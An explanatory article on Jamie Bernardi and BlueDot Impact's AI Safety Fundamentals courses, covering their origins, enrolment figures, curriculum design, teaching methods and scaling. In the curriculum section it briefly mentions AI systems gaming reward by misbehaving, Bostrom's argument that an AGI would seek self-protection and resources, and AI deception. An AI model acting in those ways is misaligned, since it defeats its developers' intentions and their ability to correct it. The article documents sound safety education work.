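# Jamie Bernardi on AI safety courses and field-building

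## Who is Jamie Bernardi, and which courses did he write about?

Jamie Bernardi is an AI policy researcher and a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety. From 2021 until about the start of 2024 he ran its AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) courses, which gave many newcomers their first structured introduction to the subject. The series was originally called AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

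The courses cover two fields, AI alignment and AI governance. AI alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Teaching newcomers is a form of field-building, which means increasing the number, skill and coordination of the people in a field rather than doing its research directly. Bernardi has published little about this work, and colleagues wrote much of the related material.

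### Before the courses

Bernardi described his early career in *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for the alumni magazine of St John's College, Cambridge. He studied physical natural sciences at the college from 2015 to 2019 and left with a master's degree in physics. For the next two years he worked as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up, where he wrote algorithms for home security products to recognise sounds such as breaking glass or a barking dog.

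During the pandemic he also started working part-time with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on "pessimistic" reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns which actions to take from a reward signal. One of the Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen, had worked out the theory with Marcus Hutter in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which starts from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in advance and forbid it. Their agent considers a set of models of how the world might work. It scores each policy by the reward it would expect under the least favourable model in the set, and follows the policy with the best score. A single number controls the size of the set, and a larger set makes the agent more cautious because it contains more ways for a plan to go wrong. The algorithm Bernardi worked on would also ask a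 human for help if it predicted that its next action might cause harm.

In July 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, awarded him $28,320 to do this full-time for eight months. The fund's payout report, *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), lists him as James Bernardi. In it, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who helped manage the fund, explained that Cohen's previous collaborator had left the project and Cohen wanted Bernardi as the replacement. Hubinger mostly deferred to Cohen's choice, noted Bernardi's solid engineering background and thought the project had a reasonable chance of working out.

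Bernardi quit Audio Analytic intending to finish the research and then do a PhD. Around then he met his future co-founders, Will Saunter and Dewi Erwan, in Cambridge. Saunter had also studied at St John's. Erwan had built prototype courses on several global problems and needed someone to run the one on AI safety. Bernardi had spent four years working his way into the field and thought other people needed a faster route. He planned to keep up his research on the side, but demand for the courses grew and they became his main job.

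### From a reading group to an online course

The course grew out of problems with an informal reading group on technical AI safety papers that Bernardi ran in Cambridge. He recalled them in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Jamie B". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the first people to take an interest in AI safety came through it.) Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return. Experienced members got little from it either, because they had to keep explaining the same basic ideas. Erwan saw the same difficulty. The group was the only regular AI safety activity in the city, and it was unclear whether people needed to know any machine learning to attend.

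In November 2020 Erwan discussed this with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum. They first tried it on ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world, partly so that those leaders could teach later rounds. Ngo and Hubinger each led a group of five through it over seven weeks between January and March 2021. Ngo then revised it heavily, and in late May Erwan opened applications for an online round that summer under EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group. He expected about 50 people to apply, but more than 250 did, which he attributed partly to lockdowns.

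Bernardi gave a slightly different account in the essay. He wrote that the organisers had tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge, and that Erwan was preparing a larger round there when the pandemic came and pushed it online. This is hard to reconcile with Erwan's dates, because the pandemic was already eight months old when Erwan and Ngo first talked. Erwan's account is probably more reliable, since he organised both rounds and wrote it before the end of 2021. Bernardi said he was working from memory, and he seems to have arrived after most of this had happened. Erwan ran the summer round largely by himself, and Bernardi most likely got involved as the team prepared the next one.

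### What the course consisted of

The summer 2021 round opened in mid-July with a talk by Ngo for participants who knew little or no machine learning. The organisers put participants with similar technical backgrounds into cohorts of about five, which stayed the same throughout. For the next seven weeks, each participant did about two hours of reading a week and joined a 1.5-hour video call with their cohort. A facilitator led the discussion and answered questions, but did not lecture. In the survey at the end, participants reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, including calls.

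Participants could then do a capstone project, with about ten hours of self-directed work over four weeks and a final discussion where they presented it. Ngo wanted the project to take people beyond reading and discussing other people's ideas to making a small contribution of their own.

Ngo's next version of the curriculum, for early 2022, gives a good idea of the content. An optional opening week covered the basics of machine learning. The first half of the course then dealt with the reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half with proposed technical solutions. The week on goals, for instance, separated two ways in which training can go wrong:

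- Outer alignment is the problem of writing down a reward that captures what the designers want from a complex task. Participants read about AI systems that had collected their reward by misbehaving in simple test problems.
- Inner alignment is the problem that a system can learn some other goal even when the designers got the reward right.

The same week included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an AGI a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Later weeks covered methods such as reward modelling, in which people's judgements of an agent's behaviour determine its reward, and interpretability, the attempt to understand in detail how neural networks work. The last taught week covered AI governance. Besides the core readings, participants had optional readings, discussion prompts and a choice of two exercises each week.

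Some applicants wanted more than a single week on governance, so in summer 2021 the organisers wrote a short governance curriculum and gave it to interested cohorts in place of the final three weeks. Only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy. For the round planned for January to March 2022, the organisers offered two full tracks, one on alignment for people with a background in mathematics or computer science and one on governance for people considering a career in policy. These became separate courses. By 2024 BlueDot Impact's *Blog* carried reports on an AI alignment course run that March and on advertising for AI governance. The overall format changed little, and Bernardi wrote in his 2024 essay that the taught course took five hours a week for eight weeks.

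### How many people took part

In August 2022 Bernardi advertised for a contractor to help automate how the courses were run, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (Jamie B, 2022). He wrote that the programme had grown from 15 participants to 230, and then to 520. His figures for 2021 do not match his colleagues'.

| Round | Applicants | Participants |
|---|---|---|
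| Pilot, January to March 2021 | no figure | 10 (Erwan); 15 (Bernardi's job post) |
| Summer 2021 | 258 or 268 (Erwan); 230 (Bernardi's essay) | 168 (Erwan); around 150 (Ngo); 230 (Bernardi's job post) |
| Early 2022 | possibly about 650 (Bernardi's job post) | 520 (Bernardi's job post) |

The safest number for summer 2021 is 168, the number of people Erwan accepted. He recorded that about 120 of them attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The figure of 230 looks like a count of applications that ended up in a list of participant numbers. In 2024 Bernardi himself used it as the number of applications, but it is lower than both of Erwan's application totals, which differ from each other for no stated reason. If 168 is right and 520 is a true count of participants, the course roughly tripled in size between summer 2021 and early 2022, a steeper rise than Bernardi's own series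 implies.

The 650 in the table comes from Bernardi's statement that 650 people had already registered interest in the next round, as many as had "ultimately applied to round 2". No count for summer 2021 is close to that. He may have been leaving out the pilot, which would make "round 2" the early 2022 round. The organisers would then have accepted about 80% of applicants, up from a little under two thirds the summer before. This is a guess, but it fits the other numbers.

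BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives another account, describing the organisation's 2021 activity only as reading groups and dating its "first AI safety course" to 2022, with 400 participants. This may be a different round from the one with 520, or the same round counted differently. BlueDot also dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, although the governance curriculum was ready in late 2021. It reports training 900 people in 2023 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026, a figure that includes biosecurity courses. In 2022, Bernardi had forecast 5,000 or more people within one to five years, across all the team's programmes. Most of the growth since then came after he had left.

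### BlueDot Impact and the move into policy

Bernardi, Erwan and Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact did not name them, describing the founders only as the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the AGI safety course and a sister course on alternative proteins. It said the new organisation would let that team focus solely on courses.

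As AI Safety Lead, Bernardi kept the AI safety strategy and course content up to date, with advice from researchers at OpenAI, the think tank RAND and elsewhere. In autumn 2023, shortly before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, he wrote that BlueDot's latest project was teaching British policymakers who were working on AI regulation. He admitted that he had expected AI safety to stay a niche subject well into the 2020s, until ChatGPT changed that.

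He moved into policy research himself soon afterwards, with a 2024 Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In the resulting paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems companies develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to also reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Bernardi continued this work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*, he planned to look for concrete proposals that governments could adopt, and for lessons that Britain and the United States could take from each other's approach to AI policy. ERA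 Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* (2024) also lists him as a research fellow at IAPS that year. An undated profile by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, describes him as an independent AI policy researcher who has worked with GovAI and IAPS, and features a piece on AI companions.

### What Bernardi wrote

Four items make up nearly all of his written work on the courses, apart from scattered forum comments:

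- The job post of 26 August 2022, which Bernardi wrote alone. It is mostly about software and scale.
- The St John's magazine article of autumn 2023, also his alone and mostly autobiographical.
- The essay of 25 March 2024 on what courses can do for a young field. This is his main statement on the subject. Adam Jones of BlueDot and Chiara Gerosa of Impact Academy commented on a draft.
- "What is writing to learn?", a short teaching guide that he and Jones wrote together, which BlueDot published on 15 July 2024.

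In one of his brief comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bernardi agreed that people lacked guidance on how to get into AI governance, and said BlueDot was still working this out too. He also gave at least two podcast interviews. The first, on the AGI Show in 2023, was with Soroush Pour, who had taken the course and credited it with much of his understanding of the field. The other, The Human Podcast's *A Safe Future Requires AI Governance & Education*, dates from after he left BlueDot.

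Most of what is known about how the early course ran comes from Erwan's long review of the summer 2021 round, and Bernardi only commented on drafts of it. The curriculum was Ngo's. Erwan also wrote BlueDot's 2023 impact summary and its May 2024 post on the careers of people who had taken the 2022 alignment course. Jones wrote most of BlueDot's 2024 posts on how well its alignment teaching and advertising worked.

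## When does a young field need a course?

Bernardi argues, in an essay he posted as Jamie B in March 2024, that a field needs a course once more people want to learn about it than its existing teaching can handle. When he was starting BlueDot Impact, he looked for write-ups on the value of education and found little that helped, so he wrote one for other people starting out in field-building. He also had a practical interest in the subject, as he notes at the start of the post that he was considering more consulting work on course design.

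### What a course does for a field

Bernardi wrote that many important problems have too few people with the right skills working on them. If nobody has heard of a problem, it needs advocacy. Once some people believe it matters, he thinks education should show them what others have already worked out and where they could contribute. He defines education as collecting what is known about a field into a sensible structure and passing it on so that people can develop their own understanding.

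Bernardi thinks a course's structure matters because a field exists when people think about a problem together within roughly the same framework. Anyone who writes a curriculum has to decide what the main problems are and how they relate, and everyone who takes the course learns that framework. He wrote that before the AISF course, each newcomer to alignment built their own framework from unordered blog posts. People who know the same basic ideas can discuss and criticise them more easily.

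He thought full agreement among experts on the curriculum was impossible. A written syllabus is useful even to people who dislike it, because they can point to what is wrong or missing. For example, a commenter on his essay noticed that BlueDot had dropped agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to be an agent with goals, from the latest version of its alignment course. The commenter called the decision reasonable and was considering a more advanced course to cover the topic. Bernardi says little about the drawback of such omissions. If most newcomers enter a field through one course, far fewer of them may ever encounter a topic it leaves out, and beginners are unlikely to notice the gap.

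A shared framework also implies a boundary around the field, and Bernardi defended one in a forum comment. Casper had argued in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that people worried about AI catastrophe should engage more with problems such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and bias. In Casper's view, these problems matter in themselves, solving them would produce tools and laws that could help with more dangerous systems later, and ignoring the people who work on them loses the AI safety community allies.

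Bernardi thought all of this was broadly true but did not think it supported the title. AI safety researchers try to imagine what future systems will be able to do and how they could go wrong. He thought some of their questions, such as how to detect deception by an AI system, would be hard to work on without a separate field. He wanted a distinct AGI safety community that newcomers could still join. He also wanted that community and people working on the safety of present-day AI to respect each other, and AGI safety researchers to know and use the others' results. Casper replied that he did not disagree, and that by "separate" he had meant two fields with no overlap at all.

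### Signs that a field is ready

Bernardi thought courses were unlikely to create interest by themselves. People only put time into a course on a subject they already care about, and most AISF participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before applying. For a field without such an audience, he recommended starting with advocacy, such as a blog post that argues that the problem matters or an interesting but undemanding talk.

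Some career stories fit this order well. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot, collects several. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, became interested in AI through a university effective altruism group and a book on existential risk, then took an early AI Safety Fundamentals course. Adam Kaufman's story fits less well. He had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a student reading group based on AI Safety Fundamentals, made most of his close friends there and gradually became convinced that the problem was urgent. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A mild interest may therefore be enough, at least when the course comes with a group of friends.

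Bernardi calls the right conditions for a course an "interest overhang", meaning more interest in a field than its existing educational sources can absorb. AI safety was an extreme case. Effective altruists had promoted it for years as a problem too few people worked on, and because so few did, it had little teaching material and few ways in. Erwan had made a similar diagnosis in his 2021 review, comparing the situation to a physicist telling everyone how exciting quantum physics is when no courses in it exist.

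It is worth checking for an overhang because a course takes a long time to build, and if nobody wants it yet, the field may have moved on by the time they do. Bernardi suggests three ways to check:

- Give an online talk that explains the field, and advertise it in communities where people might be interested. Those who come may become the first participants.
- Circulate an interest form before building the course. The number of people who sign up, and their backgrounds, help the organisers decide how to design it and how much effort to put in.
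- Interview people in the likely audience about how they are learning the subject now.

He also lists signs that it is time to start a course. One is that some people already have the skills to contribute but have no obvious place to learn more, or only a poor one. Another is that the basic ideas are mature enough to explain in 30 to 60 minutes. A third is that people in the field are spending too long explaining it to everyone who asks. He admits that the right moment is still hard to spot.

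Much of this is hindsight. By Bernardi's account, the course went online partly by accident, and the organisers discovered the size of the overhang only when the applications came in. The three checks also measure only demand, and an earlier project, RAISE, had plenty of demand but closed in 2019 after spending about two years building an online AI safety course. Its founder recalled in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) that more than 80 people had volunteered to help, and that most of the enthusiasm came from people who wanted to learn. But most of the volunteers did not turn up consistently, and money was short. In the end, one research organisation stopped its funding and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request.

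In November 2021 the founder added a note about why the Cambridge course looked likely to succeed where RAISE had not. The main reason, to the founder's surprise, was that the Cambridge organisers used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own. This suggests that having enough good writing to choose from is another sign that a field is ready for a course, and Bernardi could have listed it.

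### What the organisers get out of it

Bernardi also thought that a course benefits the people who design it. If they are hiring, it can give skilled people the background or motivation they need to apply, and it lets the organisers get to know them first. Assignments can double as small work tests, though he thought organisers should probably be open about this. Participants often bring expertise, so their questions and projects can improve the organisers' thinking. Teaching a subject is also a good way to learn it. A researcher who keeps having the same introductory conversation can send people to the curriculum instead.

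In Bernardi's most specific example, the team designing curricula often found that nobody had written a paper explaining a concept they wanted to teach. Planning the readings showed them which introductions the field still lacked. A field can have a course before its literature is complete, but RAISE's experience suggests that a small team can't fill many gaps at once.

Courses also introduce participants to each other, which Bernardi thought especially useful in a field with no established next steps. A PhD student can collaborate with someone from the course even if their supervisor knows nothing about the subject. When jobs or projects appear, participants already have a network for sharing them. He gives no figures for these benefits, so his account is best read as an organiser's experience.

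### What newcomers had in 2020

Bernardi's example of a field that needed a course was AI safety in 2020. He wrote that people who wanted to learn about it were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, or to talk to AI safety researchers. The forum was unorganised, and amateurs could not easily tell the most important posts from half-formed ideas. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured confident people, since many newcomers were afraid of looking foolish in front of an expert.

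A commenter was surprised by this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had all offered public reading guides since at least 2017, when the commenter began studying AI safety. The commenter suggested that part of the problem was that too few people knew about the guides. The AISF curriculum now had the same problem, as most people the commenter advised on careers did not know they could read it on their own.

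Someone replied that they had not known about the CHAI or 80,000 Hours material, and that the 80,000 Hours syllabus amounted to telling people to read a lot of textbooks. The commenter wondered if that description was really of MIRI's guide. They had found CHAI's list very useful and said reading textbooks is sometimes the right thing to do, but they still considered AISF a real improvement.

The guides did exist, so Bernardi's two options are an incomplete account of what was available. They varied a lot in how much they offered a beginner:

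- **80,000 Hours.** Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, wrote mainly for mathematics and computer science undergraduates planning their degrees. His reading list consists largely of textbooks on subjects such as machine learning, statistics and game theory, so the description in the comments was fair. A note on the page recommends CHAI's list as more comprehensive and up to date.
- **MIRI.** Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, wrote for people who might want to become MIRI researchers. He started with set theory, logic and probability, and then listed papers on MIRI's own research topics. Readers were supposed to learn the basics and then study one topic in depth. By March 2019 MIRI had added a notice that the guide had changed little since 2015, along with newer recommendations.
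- **CHAI.** Bensinger (2016), in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, reported that MIRI and other AI safety researchers had helped to compile CHAI's list. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* groups its entries by topic and gives each a priority from 1 to 5. This partly solved the problem of telling which readings were important.

The commenter could also have cited *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2016), which lists readings chosen for relevance or brevity and begins with articles for a popular audience. A newcomer in 2020 who knew where to look could find a short introduction and a ranked bibliography. But none of these was a course that took beginners through the main ideas week by week, with other people to discuss them, so Bernardi's broader claim that there was "no great way to learn about alignment" is largely right. 80,000 Hours seems to have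 come to a similar view, since it added a note to Leike's syllabus in April 2024 recommending the AISF curricula, among other newer resources.

The commenter's point about publicity is harder to answer, because if decent lists existed and few people found them, better curation was only part of what the field needed. Bernardi similarly warns elsewhere in the essay that hardly anyone will find or finish materials that an organiser simply puts online. The AISF course also recruited people and gave them a group to study with, which may have mattered as much as the choice of readings.

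### Could serious people teach themselves?

Some people already working in AI safety doubted that the course was necessary. They had entered the field by working through the source material on their own, and suspected that the material was good enough for anyone serious.

Bernardi thought it plausible that people willing to work the problem out from the original sources would make successful researchers. He also accepted that it made little sense to teach large numbers of people while there were so few places for them to continue afterwards. But he thought a course still helped the few who could contribute straight away. Making one's own curriculum takes a lot of time, which the best people could use in many other ways, and someone searching forums alone might miss the most important ideas. A public curriculum also lets people see what exists, so they can criticise it or fill the gaps. Every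 field also needs large numbers of people eventually.

The point about time is convincing because it holds even if these people would have succeeded anyway. The objectors were also a biased sample, since self-study had worked for them. The point about numbers is weaker, because some insiders doubted that the field needed more people. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, one told RAISE's founder that AI safety had to grow in quality more than quantity. Another sceptic of RAISE thought the most valuable work would come from people asking questions nobody had thought to ask, which is hard to teach. Bernardi does not really answer this. Kidd's case does not settle it either. He took the course and went on to run a major training programme, but he left the course out when he ranked seven influences on his career.

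The value of adding people to the field also depends on how much time is left. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader guessed that about half the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability, and said they would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Others replied that much of the useful work is outside technical research, and that newcomers often begin doing useful work in under a year.

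### Would the course speed up AGI?

Other critics worried that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this was a reasonable concern before ChatGPT, when few people had considered that AGI might be within reach. He also believed in information hazards, meaning true information that can cause harm as it spreads.

He replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and were not just curious about what AGI could do. He also said that AGI was constantly in the news after ChatGPT came out, so the course could draw very little extra attention to it.

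Applicants' statements are weak evidence, because anyone applying to a safety course has a reason to say they are interested in safety. In 2021, Erwan preferred to ask about career plans in the survey after the course, since applicants might overstate their interest to get in. Even people with sincere intentions may not end up where they planned. Erwan counted jobs at machine learning labs among the course's results, and people at those labs work both on safety and on making AI more capable.

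Bernardi presents the ChatGPT reply as one of the ways the team dealt with the concern "at the time", but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the pilot and the next two rounds. The reply is a good reason for continuing the course in 2023, but it could not have justified starting it.

Bernardi admitted that his replies did not satisfy everyone. He wrote that getting things done means making someone unhappy at some point, and that opening up the field was worth the risk of speeding up dangerous AI. He did not estimate the size of either effect. One way to start estimating them would be to count where people go after a course, as MATS has done for its own programme. In one survey of its alumni, 49% were working on AI alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. In later career data, the ratio was less favourable,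 at about eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. MATS trains people who are much closer to a research career, so its numbers may not apply to an introductory course.

Even a programme that sent equal numbers of people into capabilities and safety research could help, because safety is the smaller field. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each would cut the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes everyone has equal influence, and a few founders can matter more than hundreds of employees. Some critics argue that earlier efforts to get people interested in AI risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that field-building may therefore have done more harm than good.

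*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* accepts that field-building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting important ideas or empowering the wrong people. Its author thinks the benefits have probably been much larger, but doesn't address most of the opposing arguments. The question Bernardi's critics raised about one small course now applies to the more than $150 million that the author's team gave away in 2025.

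## How did Bernardi think courses should be designed, taught and scaled?

Bernardi advised organisers to start by deciding who the course is for. His Cambridge reading group had failed both beginners and experienced members, and he concluded that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". He told organisers to feel comfortable excluding people, and to offer those people something else where possible. An event for beginners should have "introductory" in its name. A more advanced event should state what applicants are expected to know, such as how to code a neural network with a library like PyTorch, so that people can judge whether to apply.

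Entry requirements matter because a short course can't supply missing skills. Teaching someone machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, but the taught part of AISF took about 40 hours. Bernardi wrote that an undergraduate who arrives without the skills to contribute will still lack them at the end, though the course can show them what to learn next.

In summer 2021, the team asked open questions on its application form, such as what people wanted to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote a lot and others a single sentence. Erwan found them hard to compare and thought he had probably rejected good candidates who had simply written little. On the next form, the team asked much more explicitly about experience.

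### Readings and learning objectives

Bernardi thought much of the value of designing a course came from selecting the best existing explanations of a field. Organisers don't need to get the selection right the first time, as long as they collect feedback and keep talking to practitioners. BlueDot later did this in detail. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) counted 6,118 participant ratings of the core readings, averaging 4.35 out of 5. Few of the optional readings had more than 20 readers, so Jones decided to spend most of the team's effort on the core list. These figures are a good argument for a short selection, although ratings measure whether people liked a reading, not whether they understood it.

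Bernardi covered the science of learning only briefly. He recommended setting clear learning objectives for each class and explaining how each reading relates to them. He also recommended judging what learners are ready for by using Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published in 1956. The levels in its revised form are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. For example, someone who can't yet explain inner alignment isn't ready to evaluate a proposed solution to it.

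He gave no worked example, but a participant in one of BlueDot's alignment courses copied out the first week's goals in *Key Concepts in AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*. Participants had to define foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, and describe the state of machine learning. Then they had to propose what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, contrast this with existing systems, and evaluate whether and when anyone might build one. The verbs move roughly up Bloom's levels.

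BlueDot did not always manage this. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that the session introducing AI alignment was the only one whose readings did not average above 4 out of 5. Jones thought the session's learning objectives were unclear, and some facilitators said the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough.

### Writing to learn

Bernardi also wanted students to practice the skill the course is meant to teach and then get feedback. Students can give each other feedback, but he thought feedback from an expert was best.

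In *What is writing to learn?*, Bernardi and Jones (2024) explain a writing exercise to course participants. The course proposes a topic, and each participant writes down a conclusion about it with their reasons. This should take 30 to 60 minutes and produce half a page to two pages. The purpose is to make people use what they already know and think critically about the week's readings, so the conclusion does not have to be polished or even correct. Anyone in a hurry can write a few bullet points, but people on the facilitated course need to bring something because the live discussion often draws on it. Afterwards, participants can ask someone whether they agree with the conclusion, turn the question into a longer project or publish the piece.

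Erwan explained the reasoning behind this kind of exercise in BlueDot Impact's October 2024 post *Writing is one of the best ways to learn*. He wrote that watching a video can feel like learning until the viewer tries to write down what it argued. He also cited the "generation effect", the finding that people remember information better if they produce it themselves. He reported no test of the exercise on BlueDot's own participants, but he had interviewed more than 30 people who had finished or abandoned a course project. Almost all of them said they had chosen something far too big, which a one-hour limit at least prevents.

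Participants in the June 2024 course picked up knowledge very well, but Jones rated the course as okay, not excellent, at teaching critical thinking, written communication and how to tell good research ideas from bad ones. The discussions exercised critical thinking only indirectly. Participants got little expert feedback during the projects, and some got little from their peers, who were working on other topics.

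### Running the discussion

The written exercises were the least popular part of the summer 2021 course. Participants rated them 5.74 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.80 for the discussions and 8.41 for their facilitators. Many people skipped the exercises because facilitators never asked about them in the sessions. Only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the survey, and they were probably the more committed half, so the actual results may have been worse.

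The discussions gave people a reason to keep up with the reading and a place where others took the subject seriously. About 83% of respondents felt comfortable contributing. Some of the others felt less knowledgeable than the rest of their cohort, had no strong opinions or struggled with the language. One participant suggested pushing people to take explicit positions and argue about them. Facilitators' techniques included asking participants to write discussion questions for the first ten minutes and vote on them, or having one participant summarise the readings and chair the session.

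Bernardi preferred specific prompts to open discussion. In the comments on his 2024 essay, he wrote that open discussion was sometimes less valuable, and that he would pick a few questions and help people reach a conclusion on one of them. This was a judgement from experience, but BlueDot Impact also moved towards more structured sessions. Facilitators in 2022 had only a few open-ended prompts, while BlueDot's *Template Session Plan* for March 2024 divides a typical 110-minute session into timed activities.

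In one exercise, each participant researches a real case of AI misalignment beforehand. They then pair up, and one explains their case for seven minutes without looking at notes while the other asks questions. They swap roles for another seven minutes. Several people then explain their partner's case to the full group, including what the system was supposed to do, what it did and whether this was a failure of outer or inner alignment.

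This addresses the problem from 2021, because the activity depends on people having done the exercise. Jones reported that the activity was among participants' favourites and that they felt accountable for preparing, though it went badly when someone hadn't prepared. Jones found that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussion than asking only what was wrong with it. Another activity, voting on statements about AI, worked less well when everybody agreed.

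Planned activities still need to leave time for confusion. In *Thread*, a 2023 forum discussion of the course, one participant particularly valued being able to misuse terms and be corrected. Two others wanted more time on the arguments against AI being an existential risk. Good facilitation can't make up for leaving those arguments out of the readings.

### Advice for a course on agent foundations

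Bernardi applied these ideas in his exchange with the commenter who was thinking of starting a course on conceptual alignment after BlueDot dropped agent foundations. The commenter thought most beginners would gain little from a week on the topic and might wonder why they had to study it. People who had been reading about AI safety for months or years were, in the commenter's view, a better audience. They would meet twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once to try out their own ideas on each other.

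Bernardi called the second session a fun experiment but recommended prompts for both sessions. The commenter suggested letting the cohort choose its questions at the end of the first session, which would give people time to look things up. Bernardi wanted to know exactly what knowledge the course would assume, and suggested possibly requiring the first three weeks of the alignment course. The commenter listed about a dozen concepts, and another reader proposed a glossary with one recommended post for each, so that people who were nearly ready could fill gaps in their knowledge.

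Bernardi's main advice was to consult experts before drafting a curriculum. He suggested asking three to five of them, in 30-minute interviews if possible, what they considered most important in agent foundations and what story they would tell in a curriculum. They could also name their favourite resources and explain why they chose them. The first draft would then be good enough for experts' comments to be useful, and there would be less risk that one of them would have done the whole thing differently.

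The commenter agreed but still wanted a rough draft. They would ask for each expert's views first, so as not to influence them, and then show the draft, because people find it easier to criticise something specific. This seems better than either step alone, and it fits Bernardi's view that a curriculum is useful partly because it gives people something to criticise. The commenter could also have drawn on Alignment 201, an advanced curriculum Ngo had already compiled, which had agent foundations as one of three specialist tracks.

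### Scaling to 500 people

In the August 2022 job post, Bernardi, writing as Jamie B, explained how the team sorted hundreds of people into cohorts. One program used numerical scores to group participants with similar backgrounds. People entered their availability on a web page, and a second program divided batches of about 50 participants and facilitators into cohorts of about six participants and one facilitator.

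This was already an improvement on summer 2021, when Erwan sent scheduling forms to groups of 15 participants and three facilitators. The form showed people in India only one hour of the day instead of 24, so he had to enter their availability by hand.

The post still describes a lot of manual work. Bernardi wanted to handle more than 500 people at once, which would have required roughly the following:

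- **Cohorts.** 500 participants in groups of six make 84 cohorts, with a few places to spare. If each facilitator takes one cohort, the course needs 84 facilitators.
- **Grouping.** This took 80 hours a week for two to three weeks, or 160 to 240 hours. Bernardi did not say how many participants this was for, but the latest round had 520.
- **Switching.** Finding another cohort for people who could not make their usual time took 5 to 10 hours a week for 500 people. Over eight weeks that comes to 40 to 80 hours.

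The organisers therefore spent between 200 and 320 hours on these two tasks. Facilitators spent much more time on the course. In 2021 they reported working 2.6 hours a week outside the 1.5-hour call. At that rate, 84 facilitators would work about 344 hours a week including the call, or some 2,750 hours over eight weeks. Better software could save the organisers time, but it could do little to reduce the number of skilled people the course needed.

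BlueDot dealt with the two problems separately. In a May 2024 post for BlueDot Impact, Erwan wrote that evaluating applications for the 2022 alignment course had taken two people two weeks, and logistics had taken one person another three months full-time. By 2024, software handled most of this work, including grouping and cohort switching, and logistics took about 0.2 of a full-time job. Over three months, that reduces logistics from thirteen weeks of work to less than three, not counting the time spent building the software. Some participants also had trouble with the software. In the survey after the March 2024 course, 16% of responses mentioned technical problems such as lost exercise answers.

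BlueDot began hiring Teaching Fellows, who led 5 to 10 cohorts each instead of one or two. At that rate, 84 cohorts would need between 9 and 17 people. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, a 2024 job advert, offered £4,900 to £9,600 per round for 15 to 30 hours a week. That is about three hours a week per cohort, down from 4.1 in 2021, presumably because a fellow can prepare once for several groups. BlueDot said facilitators with multiple cohorts tended to teach better and give more useful feedback on the curriculum. This is plausible, though good facilitators may also be more likely to take on more groups.

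In March 2024 BlueDot Impact moved participants into new cohorts for the project phase so that those with similar projects could help each other. Participants found the change confusing and felt less connected to their new groups, and staff had to rearrange many of the meetings. BlueDot kept cohorts together from the next round. Matching people by background or topic probably works best before they get to know each other.

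Bernardi had also hoped to package the team's software for local groups, which he expected to be better for making connections. That has largely happened. Landes (2026) explains in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that anyone can adapt the exercises and discussion documents, and use the facilitator training materials and most of the software, if they credit BlueDot and give their course a different name. BlueDot does not have to find facilitators for these versions, but it has little control over their quality.

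### A weekend or a single book

Other organisers changed the format more radically. Over a weekend in June 2022, a small group, including an organiser from Harvard's effective altruism group, covered seven weeks of the AISF alignment curriculum. They met from about 9:15 to 3:30 each day. They covered three weeks' material on Friday, three on Saturday and one on Sunday, and spent the remaining time on further reading and presentations.

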